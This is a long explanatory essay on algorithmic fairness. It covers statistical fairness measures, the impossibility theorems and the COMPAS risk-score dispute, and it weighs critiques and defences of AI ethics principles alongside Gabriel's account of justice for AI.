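# Algorithmic justice and AI ethics principles: does fairness depend on systems of oppression as well as on the model?

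## How fairness is measured in a single model

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions treat individuals and groups fairly. Fairness is among the AI ethics principles, the short lists of values that companies, governments and professional bodies issue to guide AI development. Computer scientists have turned it into statistical conditions that can be tested on a single model. Algorithmic justice judges algorithms by their part in just or unjust social arrangements, including who holds power over whom, and its advocates doubt that statistical tests can settle whether a model is fair. In this debate, oppression means that institutions and norms systematically disadvantage a social group, whether or not anyone intends it. The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for social processes that put groups at risk of domination or deprivation even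 though most participants follow accepted rules. The question is whether a model's fairness depends on such conditions as well as on the model, so that a model could pass every statistical test and still be unfair.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that algorithms which satisfy fairness standards often worsen oppression and legitimize unjust institutions. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) reports a related complaint from sociologists that fairness research focuses on models and datasets and neglects the institutions behind them. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) goes further and treats the research, training and deployment of algorithms as a social institution. These critics object to a small family of formulas that require little more than counting.

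### From records to decisions

A risk-scoring model is trained on records of past cases, with one row per person. Most columns hold what an official or a bank could know at the time, such as age, income or earlier arrests. One column, the target variable, records what happened afterwards, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years. The model learns to predict this variable, which is often a stand-in for what the user cares about. A court, for example, wants to know about crimes but has records of arrests. Training finds patterns that link the other columns to the target and produces a function that scores each new person. Ideally, the score equals the frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded features. A score of 0.7 then means that 70 in 100 such people have the outcome, but it does not show which 70.

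To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold and treat people above it differently from people below it. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong flag is as bad as a missed case, the threshold is one half. If a bad loan costs a bank six times what a good one earns, the bank does best to lend only when the chance of repayment exceeds six in seven. In a courtroom, the score usually goes to a judge, who makes the decision.

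Withholding race or sex from a model rarely makes it fair, because other features carry the same information. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature reveals little, but a browsing history contains many, and together they identify a person's sex fairly accurately. A model trained without data on sex can therefore in effect reconstruct it from the other features. For this reason, researchers compare the model's results across groups, regardless of which features it was given.

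### Three measures

Suppose the tool flags everyone whose score is above the threshold. True positives (TP) are flagged people who have the outcome, and false positives (FP) are flagged people who do not. False negatives (FN) are people the tool passes over who do have the outcome; true negatives (TN) are the rest. "Positive" carries no praise here, since the outcome may be a new arrest. Five rates follow from the four counts:

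- Base rate: p = (TP + FN) / everyone in the group. The share of the group that has the outcome.
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN). Among people without the outcome, the share the tool flags.
- False negative rate: FNR = FN / (FN + TP). Among people with the outcome, the share the tool misses.
- Positive predictive value: PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Among flagged people, the share with the outcome.
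- False omission rate: FOR = FN / (FN + TN). Among people the tool passes over, the share with the outcome.

The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* at one point defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, but that quantity is 1 − PPV. In the best-known dataset in the field, which compares two racial groups, the group with the higher false positive rate has the lower 1 − PPV.

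A model-level fairness measure is a statistical condition on one model's predictions, checked by comparing groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, which *Classification* reduces to three basic types. The simplest is **statistical parity**: equal shares of each group receive the favourable decision. Since the tool either flags a person or does not, that comes to

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B).

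Requiring equal selection rates across groups is most clearly appealing in hiring or admissions, where one may think that all groups have an equal claim to the places. But a company could meet this requirement by selecting the same share of applicants from two groups, choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees would then do worse in the job, giving their group a bad record. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds the measure hard to justify at all for predictions of reoffending.

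**Separation** requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(flagged | no outcome, A) = P(flagged | no outcome, B), and
P(not flagged | outcome, A) = P(not flagged | outcome, B).

Separation requires equal error rates across groups, on the view that people with the same outcome should have faced the same chance of a mistake. It focuses on who is affected by the model's errors. Critics reply that when base rates differ between groups, even the most accurate possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalising them makes predictions for some group less accurate than they could be. Separation also takes the target variable as given, so equal error rates achieve little if the recorded outcome already reflects an injustice.

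**Sufficiency** requires that the same prediction go with the same frequency of the outcome in every group:

P(outcome | flagged, A) = P(outcome | flagged, B), and
P(outcome | not flagged, A) = P(outcome | not flagged, B).

For a yes/no tool, sufficiency requires both positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) to match across groups. Chouldechova calls equal PPV alone predictive parity. The best argument for sufficiency concerns the person who uses the score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score corresponds to different outcome frequencies in two groups, a decision-maker who knows this has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

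Models also often satisfy sufficiency without being designed to. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. They imposed no fairness condition, yet the scores were well calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A score is calibrated within a group if 70% of the members who score 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Ordinary training tends to produce this result whenever the model can distinguish the groups, so reporting that a score is calibrated is not much evidence that a developer took care to make it fair.

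But calibrated scores do not guarantee sufficient decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and everyone above it scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If half of the flagged people in one group score 0.9, the group's PPV is 75%. If only a quarter of those in the other group do, its PPV is 67.5%. Being flagged therefore implies a different probability in each group, even though each score means the same thing in both. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) treats this as the general case for a single threshold, and gives a procedure that restores sufficiency by using a separate rule for each group and making some decisions at random.

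### A worked example

Suppose a tool predicts an outcome for two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome. In both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags have the outcome, and the tool misses 30% of those who have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged rightly (TP) | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged wrongly (FP) | 150 | 60 |
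| Missed (FN) | 150 | 60 |
| Rightly passed over (TN) | 350 | 740 |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% |
| FPR | 30% | 7.5% |
| FOR | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who will not have the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B: 150 of 500 against 60 of 800. Separation fails, although half of it (the false negative rate) holds. Statistical parity fails too, with 50% flagged against 20%. Predictive parity holds. Full sufficiency does not, because 30% of the people passed over in group A have the outcome and only 7.5% in group B. (The last two rows match only because this tool happens to flag exactly as many people as have the outcome.)

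Nobody needs to have built the gap in false positive rates into the tool. Chouldechova derives it from an identity that holds for any yes/no prediction. In a group of n people, the tool rightly flags n × p × (1 − FNR). For each right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the n × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

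For group A this is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.30, and for group B it is 0.25 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.075. The groups differ only in the first factor, the odds of the outcome, which are four times as high in group A.

Adjusting the tool can remove one inequality, but another then appears or grows. If PPV stays at 70% in both groups and group A's false positive rate falls to 7.5%, the tool must miss 82.5% of the people in group A who have the outcome. If both error rates are instead held at 30% in both groups, which satisfies separation, the tool flags 380 people in group B, 240 of them wrongly. Its flags are then right 37% of the time in group B, compared with 70% in group A. Satisfying sufficiency in full widens the gap in false positive rates. If better data let the tool cut group A's FOR to 7.5%, with PPV still at 70% and group B unchanged, it would have to flag 680 people in group A, 204 of them wrongly.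 Group A's false positive rate would rise to 40.8% even though the tool had become more accurate.

### The impossibility result

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a more sophisticated model could not avoid the choice, and their proof covers scores as well as flags. It concerns meeting three conditions together: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. The last two conditions are the equivalent of separation for scores.

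The reason the three conflict takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, or

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If the groups have different base rates, this can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

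There are two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions but doesn't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, but such a score is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions. Their proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as well as to software.

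Chouldechova's identity leads to the same conclusion for yes/no decisions. If two groups have equal PPV but unequal base rates, they cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, unless the tool makes no false positives or flags nobody who has the outcome. Even these exceptions violate full sufficiency unless prediction is perfect. When base rates differ, statistical parity is also incompatible with sufficiency, and it is compatible with separation only if a flag carries no information about the outcome.

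Setting a different threshold for each group can avoid part of this problem. The theorem applies when both conditions concern the same object, but the score and the decisions are different objects, so the score can be calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates. However, the decision rule then uses group membership openly. Green notes that United States antidiscrimination law would generally bar attempts to give up sufficiency for another measure.

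### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It does not use race as an input. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

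In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept the pretrial cases, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations, and treated any score above 4, the top of the "low" band, as a flag. Their counts give these rates:

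| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39.4% (966 of 2,454) |
| FPR | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| FNR | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| PPV | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |
| FOR | 35.0% (532 of 1,522) | 28.8% (461 of 1,600) |

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

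Northpointe answered from the PPV row. A higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, and the company called the disparity in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions. Academic defenders added that the scores were calibrated by race. ProPublica replied that this was how things looked to the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal stood somewhere else. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman to the same effect: a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. (The reply also stumbles over the denominator. It gives 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk defendants who were misclassified. Those shares are in fact 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones.)

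Each side was right about its own measure. COMPAS failed separation by a wide margin but came close to predictive parity. Chouldechova's check found it approximately calibrated, though at ProPublica's cut-off, Black defendants rated "low" were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same rating. By the end of 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* had reported that four groups of scholars, working separately, had concluded that no score could satisfy both measures while arrest rates differed between the two groups of defendants.

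Some imbalance was inevitable, but the size and direction of the gap that ProPublica found depended partly on where the cut-off lay and on the decision to use the same one for everybody. When the counts are put into the identity, the ratio of the two false positive rates, about 1.9, splits into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants contributes 0.85, which lowers the ratio. The difference in false negative rates contributes the remaining 1.38, because a single cut-off, applied to a group with higher scores, flags more of its reoffenders and also more of the people who don't reoffend. Chouldechova showed that the scores could be reinterpreted so that they were wrong equally often about both races. A flag was then right for 69% of flagged Black defendants and, as before, 59% of flagged white defendants. Broward County told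 ProPublica that it had made no changes.

The effect of a gap in false positive rates depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and all others the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added twelve months, the COMPAS figures would mean about two and a half extra months, on average, for Black defendants with no new arrest. If a flag instead brought help, such as support after release, the group with the higher false positive rate could benefit.

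*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more serious problem is that every figure in the dispute counts arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, both sides' calculations could be misleading.

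Philosophers still disagree about which of these measures, if any, captures fairness. All of them depend only on how often each combination of group membership, prediction and outcome occurs. With two groups, a yes/no prediction and a yes/no outcome, there are eight combinations, and their frequencies determine the result of every test above. *Classification* illustrates the limitation with two cases that can have the same difference in acceptance rates. In the first, a decision-maker rejects people out of spite towards their group. In the second, the decision-maker has no such malice, but an inequality elsewhere in society gave the other group an advantage long before anyone applied.

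## What AI ethics principles say about fairness, and why critics reject them

Most codes of AI ethics include fairness but don't specify what it requires, so they give little help to a developer who has to choose between separation and sufficiency. Critics conclude that the codes are worthless. Defenders answer that a principle can be useful without containing a formula.

### What the codes contain

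Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The survey groups their contents under eleven principles, none of which appears in all 84 documents. Transparency appears in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity, which mostly concerns support for people whose work AI threatens, appears in six.

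The 68 documents differ in what they mean by fairness. Jobin and colleagues grouped more than a dozen ideas under justice and fairness, including equality, bias, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits. A document could be counted for recommending diverse training data or for demanding a right of appeal. Companies wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and bias, while public bodies stressed the effects of AI on jobs and democracy. The proposed remedies ranged from technical standards and audits to legal rights and government action.

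The Australian government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the fairness principle as requiring AI systems to be inclusive and accessible and to avoid unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups. Because this definition relies on the word "unfair", developers still have to decide which kinds of discrimination count. The Université de Montréal's Montréal Declaration goes much further. Under it, AI development "must help eliminate relationships of domination between groups and people" that rest on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. This is close to what advocates of algorithmic justice want, so not every code is just a call for better statistics.

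### From a principle to a metric

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes how principles are put into practice in stages. A principle has to become a norm for a particular setting, and the norm has to become a requirement that developers can build to. Neither step can be deduced without knowing the technology, the setting and the local rules. Each step therefore involves a moral decision that needs its own justification, and people who agree on a principle may reasonably reject a requirement derived from it.

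A company that wants its hiring software to satisfy the Australian principle first needs a norm that specifies what unfair discrimination in hiring is. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 handbook chapter, cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who divided fairness into a constant part, treating like cases alike, and a varying criterion for which cases are alike. The company will probably choose merit as its criterion, so that equally capable applicants have equal chances. This leaves out how people come to be capable. The chapter points out that people who had fewer opportunities to develop a talent have less of it to show. It also draws on Iris Marion Young's argument that judgements of merit contain the employer's own preferences about behaviour and temperament.

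The next step is to set a requirement, for example that the software must not reject capable women more often than capable men. To check this, the company needs a record of who is capable, so it uses the ratings that supervisors gave past employees after a year as a substitute for ability. The requirement also does not cover groups the company does not compare, such as migrants or older women.

The last step is the metric, which is equal false negative rates for men and women. This means that the software turns away the same share of well-rated people in both groups. The metric covers only half of separation, which also requires equal false positive rates, and it leaves out sufficiency.

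Some invented numbers show how far the metric can differ from the requirement. Suppose 200 men and 100 women had good ratings, and the software would have rejected 40 of the men and 20 of the women. Both rates are 20%, so the software passes. But suppose supervisors underrated another 50 women who did the job just as well, and the software, having learned from the ratings, would have rejected 40 of them. The audit report would still show equal rates, even though the software would have rejected 60 of 150 capable women, or 40%, twice the rate for capable men.

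Gao and colleagues looked for ethics principles in the files that developers write to instruct AI coding agents, which are systems that write software. They used two language models to classify 40,079 such files, from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, against the Australian principles. Fairness appeared in 5.6% of the files. The researchers read 93 of these and found instructions about translating text into other languages, making software usable for people with disabilities and writing for non-experts. None concerned discrimination or bias, although the Australian fairness principle covers both. Many of these projects presumably make no decisions about people, and the researchers counted any instruction that matched a principle, whatever the developer's motive. Even so, the parts of fairness that appeared in the files were those that are easy to turn into engineering tasks.

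### Munn's three charges

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, media scholar Luke Munn (2022) calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

He argues that the principles are meaningless because nobody agrees on what their terms mean. The Montréal Declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but the computing that helps people communicate and trade also emits carbon that harms other creatures. Oil and gas companies present their use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. A company can define such a word to fit a product it has already designed, and then claim to have met the principle.

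Munn calls the principles "isolated" because they sit in an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics. He cites a survey of more than 200 women with long careers in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. He also cites a review that found 12 Australian university curricula covered professional conduct but neglected the good of society. He writes, "Unethical AI is the logical byproduct of an unethical industry." His evidence is about how the industry treats women and trains engineers. His argument also depends on companies with worse cultures building less fair products, which he does not show.

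The principles have no force because breaking them carries no penalty. In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to check the company's projects against its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to veto or halt a project.

Munn's best evidence that codes fail to change behaviour is an experiment with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could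 open the full text. Everyone then faced 11 decisions, such as whether to build software that evades an official test, and chose one of two actions or "unsure". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any decision, among either students or professionals.

This result is weaker than Munn makes it sound. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested only whether the code added anything to general encouragement. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it could also have missed a fairly large effect. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In another situation, nearly all the students made the same choice with or without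 the code, so there was little room for it to have an effect. None of the six software topics was about fairness between groups. McNamara and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in other fields. Several found that people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

Knowing about a real case may have mattered more. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal, and none of them had been willing to build the test-evading software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing. The comparison was not randomised, so the students who followed the news may already have been more scrupulous.

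Munn also cites two interview studies by Vakkuri and colleagues. In the first, every participant at five companies that developed AI called ethics important, but all said their development practices did not take it into account. The later study, of startups, found "complete ignorance of ethical consideration". These interviews are more directly about AI than the ACM experiment, but they cover few companies.

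### Medicine and ethics washing

Mittelstadt made a narrower case three years before Munn. Many AI codes had settled on principles like those of medical ethics, which have had some success in medicine. He argues that medicine's principles work because of four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health, and the law requires them to put patients' interests first, whereas developers owe their main duty to an employer, whose duty is to its shareholders. Medical principles have also been revised over a long history. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Abuses forced later revisions. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents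 turn medical principles into everyday rules, but methods for doing the same in software have mostly stayed in universities. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, while the ACM can only expel a member, who can go on writing software.

Hospitals and drug companies also answer to budgets and investors, but Mittelstadt argues that they do so under strict regulations that protect patients, and that nothing of comparable scope protects the people whom AI systems judge. He also reports a meta-analysis of research on professional codes in general, which found that the existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This finding is more informative than the ACM experiment because it separates the effect of a code's text from that of the institution behind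 it. It supports the charge of toothlessness but counts against the conclusion that codes are useless. Mittelstadt's proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding organisations responsible as well as individual engineers.

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", a term modelled on greenwashing, when they adopt ethical language or committees to improve their image or head off regulation while changing little. Mittelstadt finds the accusation hard to dismiss, since a company gives up nothing by signing a vague code and lawmakers may delay regulation because it has signed. But a motive is difficult to prove, and the principle itself is not at fault. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) describe washing as the gap between what a company has promised and what it regularly does, so a critic has to examine a particular company's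 conduct to support the charge.

A company can also fail its principles without any wish to deceive. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but loses its influence over decisions. For instance, competition may shorten the time for review, or a review team may be able to advise but not stop a launch. He compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition can weaken oversight even at companies with established procedures. He relies on corporate documents, public statements and reports on governance disputes, so it is hard to tell how any one decision was made. The concept is still useful because it covers cases where an ethics team lacks power even though the people running it are sincere.

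### The case for the codes

Defenders of guidelines answer each of Munn's charges. On vagueness, they cite the impossibility result, which means that developers usually have to choose between fairness measures. The right choice in one setting may be wrong in another, so they argue that a principle should not fix one measure for every use. A code can instead require developers to choose a measure, test the system against it, and disclose both the choice and the method. Its conditions need to be clear enough for a person to judge whether the developer has met them, but it does not have to supply the technical solution.

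One set of guidelines that defenders cite has seven principles and more than 70 requirements. They require developers to weigh a system's performance against how well they can explain its results, and they give some direction: performance may matter more in healthcare, explanation matters more in policing, and recruitment needs both. Munn has moved towards the defenders' position. In an interview in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix, 2022), he declined to call a professional code fruitless. He thought codes were a good starting point if a profession agreed on what a word such as "transparency" meant for its own work.

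So ethics codes need not be meaningless, although those that stop at a list of values are. Even when a code goes further, the company still makes the choice, and disclosure protects people only if they can act on it. Unlike a dissatisfied customer, who can buy another product, a defendant in Broward County could not ask for a risk score with equal error rates instead of COMPAS.

Defenders accept that a code can't be enforced on its own, but they deny that this is a fault in the code, because they treat enforcement as a separate task. A code can feed into technical standards, which lawmakers can then refer to. Companies could also declare in a legally binding form which guidelines they follow, and so become liable if they break them. Defenders compare this to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet European rules on health, safety and the environment. But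 the CE mark has force because European law requires it for the products it covers.

Defenders respond to the criticism about isolation by noting that some guidelines already deal with company culture. These guidelines call for open communication with the people a system affects and for reviewers of different sexes, ages and ethnicities. But a company with a bad culture would still have to carry out these instructions, which is Munn's original objection.

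The last complaint is that Munn picks weak examples. Bad codes do not prove that all codes must fail, and most codes were only a few years old when he wrote. The complaint is fair, but the defence has the same weakness because it relies heavily on one unusually detailed set of guidelines. A well-drafted requirement is not evidence that any company has followed it.

### Principles in practice since 2022

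Newer research suggests that the picture of an industry that ignores ethics is out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. It found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical problems, work on them had become more routine, and companies made more use of toolkits, guidelines and documentation. Practitioners still lacked enough training and organisational support, and general-purpose tools often did not suit a particular product. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft Research. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is a good guide to what practitioners report but offers little evidence about the effects of ethics principles.

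A survey by Smith, Mittelstadt and colleagues addresses that question more directly. They surveyed 303 people in product management roles and interviewed 25 product managers about generative AI. About 80% of the survey respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice, and 30% had tested for fairness or bias. Respondents whose employers had AI principles had higher odds of following each practice in the survey, from 1.8 times the odds for protecting data privacy to 7.1 times for taking training in responsible AI. For respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI, the odds were 2.2 to 14.4 times as high. Odds exaggerate the difference in how many people follow a practice. For example, if 20% of people would take training without principles, seven times the odds would raise the share to 64%, about three times as many.

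These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that principles are useless, but they do not show that principles changed anyone's behaviour. Companies that already care about ethics are more likely both to publish principles and to test for bias, and the respondents were describing their own conduct. The survey also gives Munn some support. 77% of respondents had difficulty with a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, and one interviewee said that promotions depended on shipping products.

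Isolation also persists. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, a 2025 survey of practitioners, found that around 30% of respondents never worked with experts from outside technology, such as ethicists, sociologists or lawyers, and only about 4% always did. Yet respondents tended to feel responsible for the ethical effects of what they built. Many developers take ethics seriously but rarely meet anyone who studies the people their systems affect. This criticism is more modest than Munn's and better supported.

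Companies have also turned principles into procedures. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a 2026 case study of OpenAI, mentions risk management, evaluation benchmarks and incident reporting, along with scholars' warnings that a published ethics statement can replace real accountability. The clearest change is the European Union's AI Act, which sets binding obligations based on a system's level of risk. The criticism that ethics codes lack enforcement no longer applies where such a law covers the same issues, but it still applies to codes that remain voluntary, such as Australia's principles.

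### Munn's two alternatives

Munn considers the codes a dangerous distraction because they use up money and expertise that could go elsewhere. He gives no figures, but he describes two uses he thinks are better.

One is to think more broadly, about what he calls AI justice. He draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea that an algorithm's moral properties come from the social systems around it, and concludes that ethics has to deal with systems of oppression. In practice, developers would work with people whom AI affects but companies rarely consult, such as children, migrants and people of colour. They would also ask who has had the power to define fairness, and whether the definition served them.

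The other is to think more narrowly, about accuracy and auditing. Munn praises audits of facial analysis software and "datasheets" that record how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. "Model cards" similarly report how well a trained model performs for different groups. He wants these tools backed by fines, lawsuits or bans, so that companies have to act on what audits find.

Defenders of the codes reply that the guidelines already include much of this. Transparency is the most common principle, many guidelines call for audits, and the Montréal Declaration addresses domination. This is true, but Munn's complaint was that such words change nothing. The same complaint applies to his own proposals until somebody funds them and makes them binding. "Justice" and "oppression" are also at least as contested as "fairness", and Munn admits that nobody yet knows what decolonising AI,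 one strand of the broader programme, would involve.

The two alternatives can support each other. Somebody has to decide which groups an audit compares and which errors matter, and the people who live with a system's mistakes are well placed to advise. A community that suspects a system of harming it needs the kind of evidence an audit produces. But the alternatives can conflict. Munn complains that calling a model "biased" and adjusting it is far too narrow a response, and then recommends work that does much the same. Suppose a tool predicts arrests equally accurately for every group, and police use it to concentrate on one poor neighbourhood. An audit of accuracy would support keeping the tool, while an analysis of oppression might support scrapping it. Munn gives no rule for deciding between them.

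## Whether fairness belongs to the model or to its use in society

Munn's idea of AI justice rests on a sentence in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* by Iason Gabriel (2022), who works at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel writes that the moral properties of algorithms are "not internal to the models themselves" but a product of the social systems in which people deploy them. If that is right, no statistical test of a model's predictions could show by itself that the model is fair. But the sentence can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others. Gabriel states it in his introduction without arguing for it. His main argument is about whether principles of justice apply to AI at all.

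### AI in the basic structure

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "basic structure" for the major institutions, such as a society's constitution, property law, economy and families, that together assign rights and shape how people share the benefits of cooperation. He held that principles of distributive justice govern this structure and leave people fairly free elsewhere to pursue their own aims. Rawls said little about technology, but Gabriel argues that these institutions consist of people and technology acting together, and that AI increasingly shapes how they work. Courts consult risk scores before granting bail, and welfare offices and lenders use algorithms to decide who qualifies for benefits or a mortgage. These systems also change the practices they become part of. In an example Gabriel takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, an engineer's study of a bridge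 doesn't affect the bridge, but a credit score that marks a borrower as risky makes the loan more expensive and default more likely.

Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of distributive justice to a practice, and argues that both now apply to these AI systems. The first is that ordinary transactions, each acceptable in itself, can add up to so much inequality that the poorest have to take whatever terms the rich offer. Some institutions have to counteract this, and algorithms that turn a person's past choices into future opportunities can help or make it worse. The second is that the practice profoundly affects people's life chances, as a tool that can end somebody's food subsidy plainly does.

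This is a good argument for holding a welfare algorithm to principles of justice instead of leaving it to its owner's preferences, but it doesn't show that models have no moral properties of their own. Tax law is part of the basic structure too, and people can still call a particular tax unjust. Gabriel compares biased software with prejudiced officials, and suggests that the software's errors may be worse because it could have done better than a person. That comparison makes most sense if something can be wrong with the software itself.

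### Three claims in one sentence

The most modest reading of Gabriel's sentence is that a model's effects on people depend on where people use it. One example of a model that helps people in one place and harms them in another is enough to support this claim. Hardly anybody disputes it, and it could be true even if the model is fair everywhere and some people misuse it.

A stronger claim is that nobody can tell whether a model is fair without knowing its setting. Supporting this claim requires two cases in which the predictions and error rates are the same but only one of the models is fair. Even if the claim is true, the model itself could still be unfair, just as a ladder can be too short even though the length needed depends on the wall.

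The strongest claim is that models cannot be fair or unfair, so calling one unfair is a category mistake. Supporters would have to show that every complaint about an unfair model is really about someone's decision or an institution. One convincing case of a model that is unfair before anyone acts on it would refute the claim.

### Detaining people or helping them

If a county used COMPAS scores to decide who gets drug treatment or help with housing, instead of whom to keep in jail, a wrong flag would do the defendant little harm. The people with a complaint would be those who needed help but weren't flagged. Among defendants who were later rearrested, COMPAS missed a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants, so white defendants would have reason to complain about the same scores that gave Black defendants reason to complain about detention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy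 credits the legal scholar Sandra Mayson and the philosopher David Grant with the general point that a higher false positive rate seems unfair when it leads to prison but not when it leads to services.

The same mistake can also harm one group more than another within a single use. If a court sets bail too high, a poor family suffers more than a rich one. The philosopher Robert Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm errors do to each group, which may mean setting different thresholds for different groups.

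This example establishes the claim about effects and shows that choosing between false positives and false negatives requires knowing the consequences of each. But a defender of model-level measures can reply that the predictions are equally good or bad in both counties, and that only the allocation differs. On this view, fair prediction depends on whether a model assesses people without bias, and fair allocation depends on who receives the benefits and burdens.

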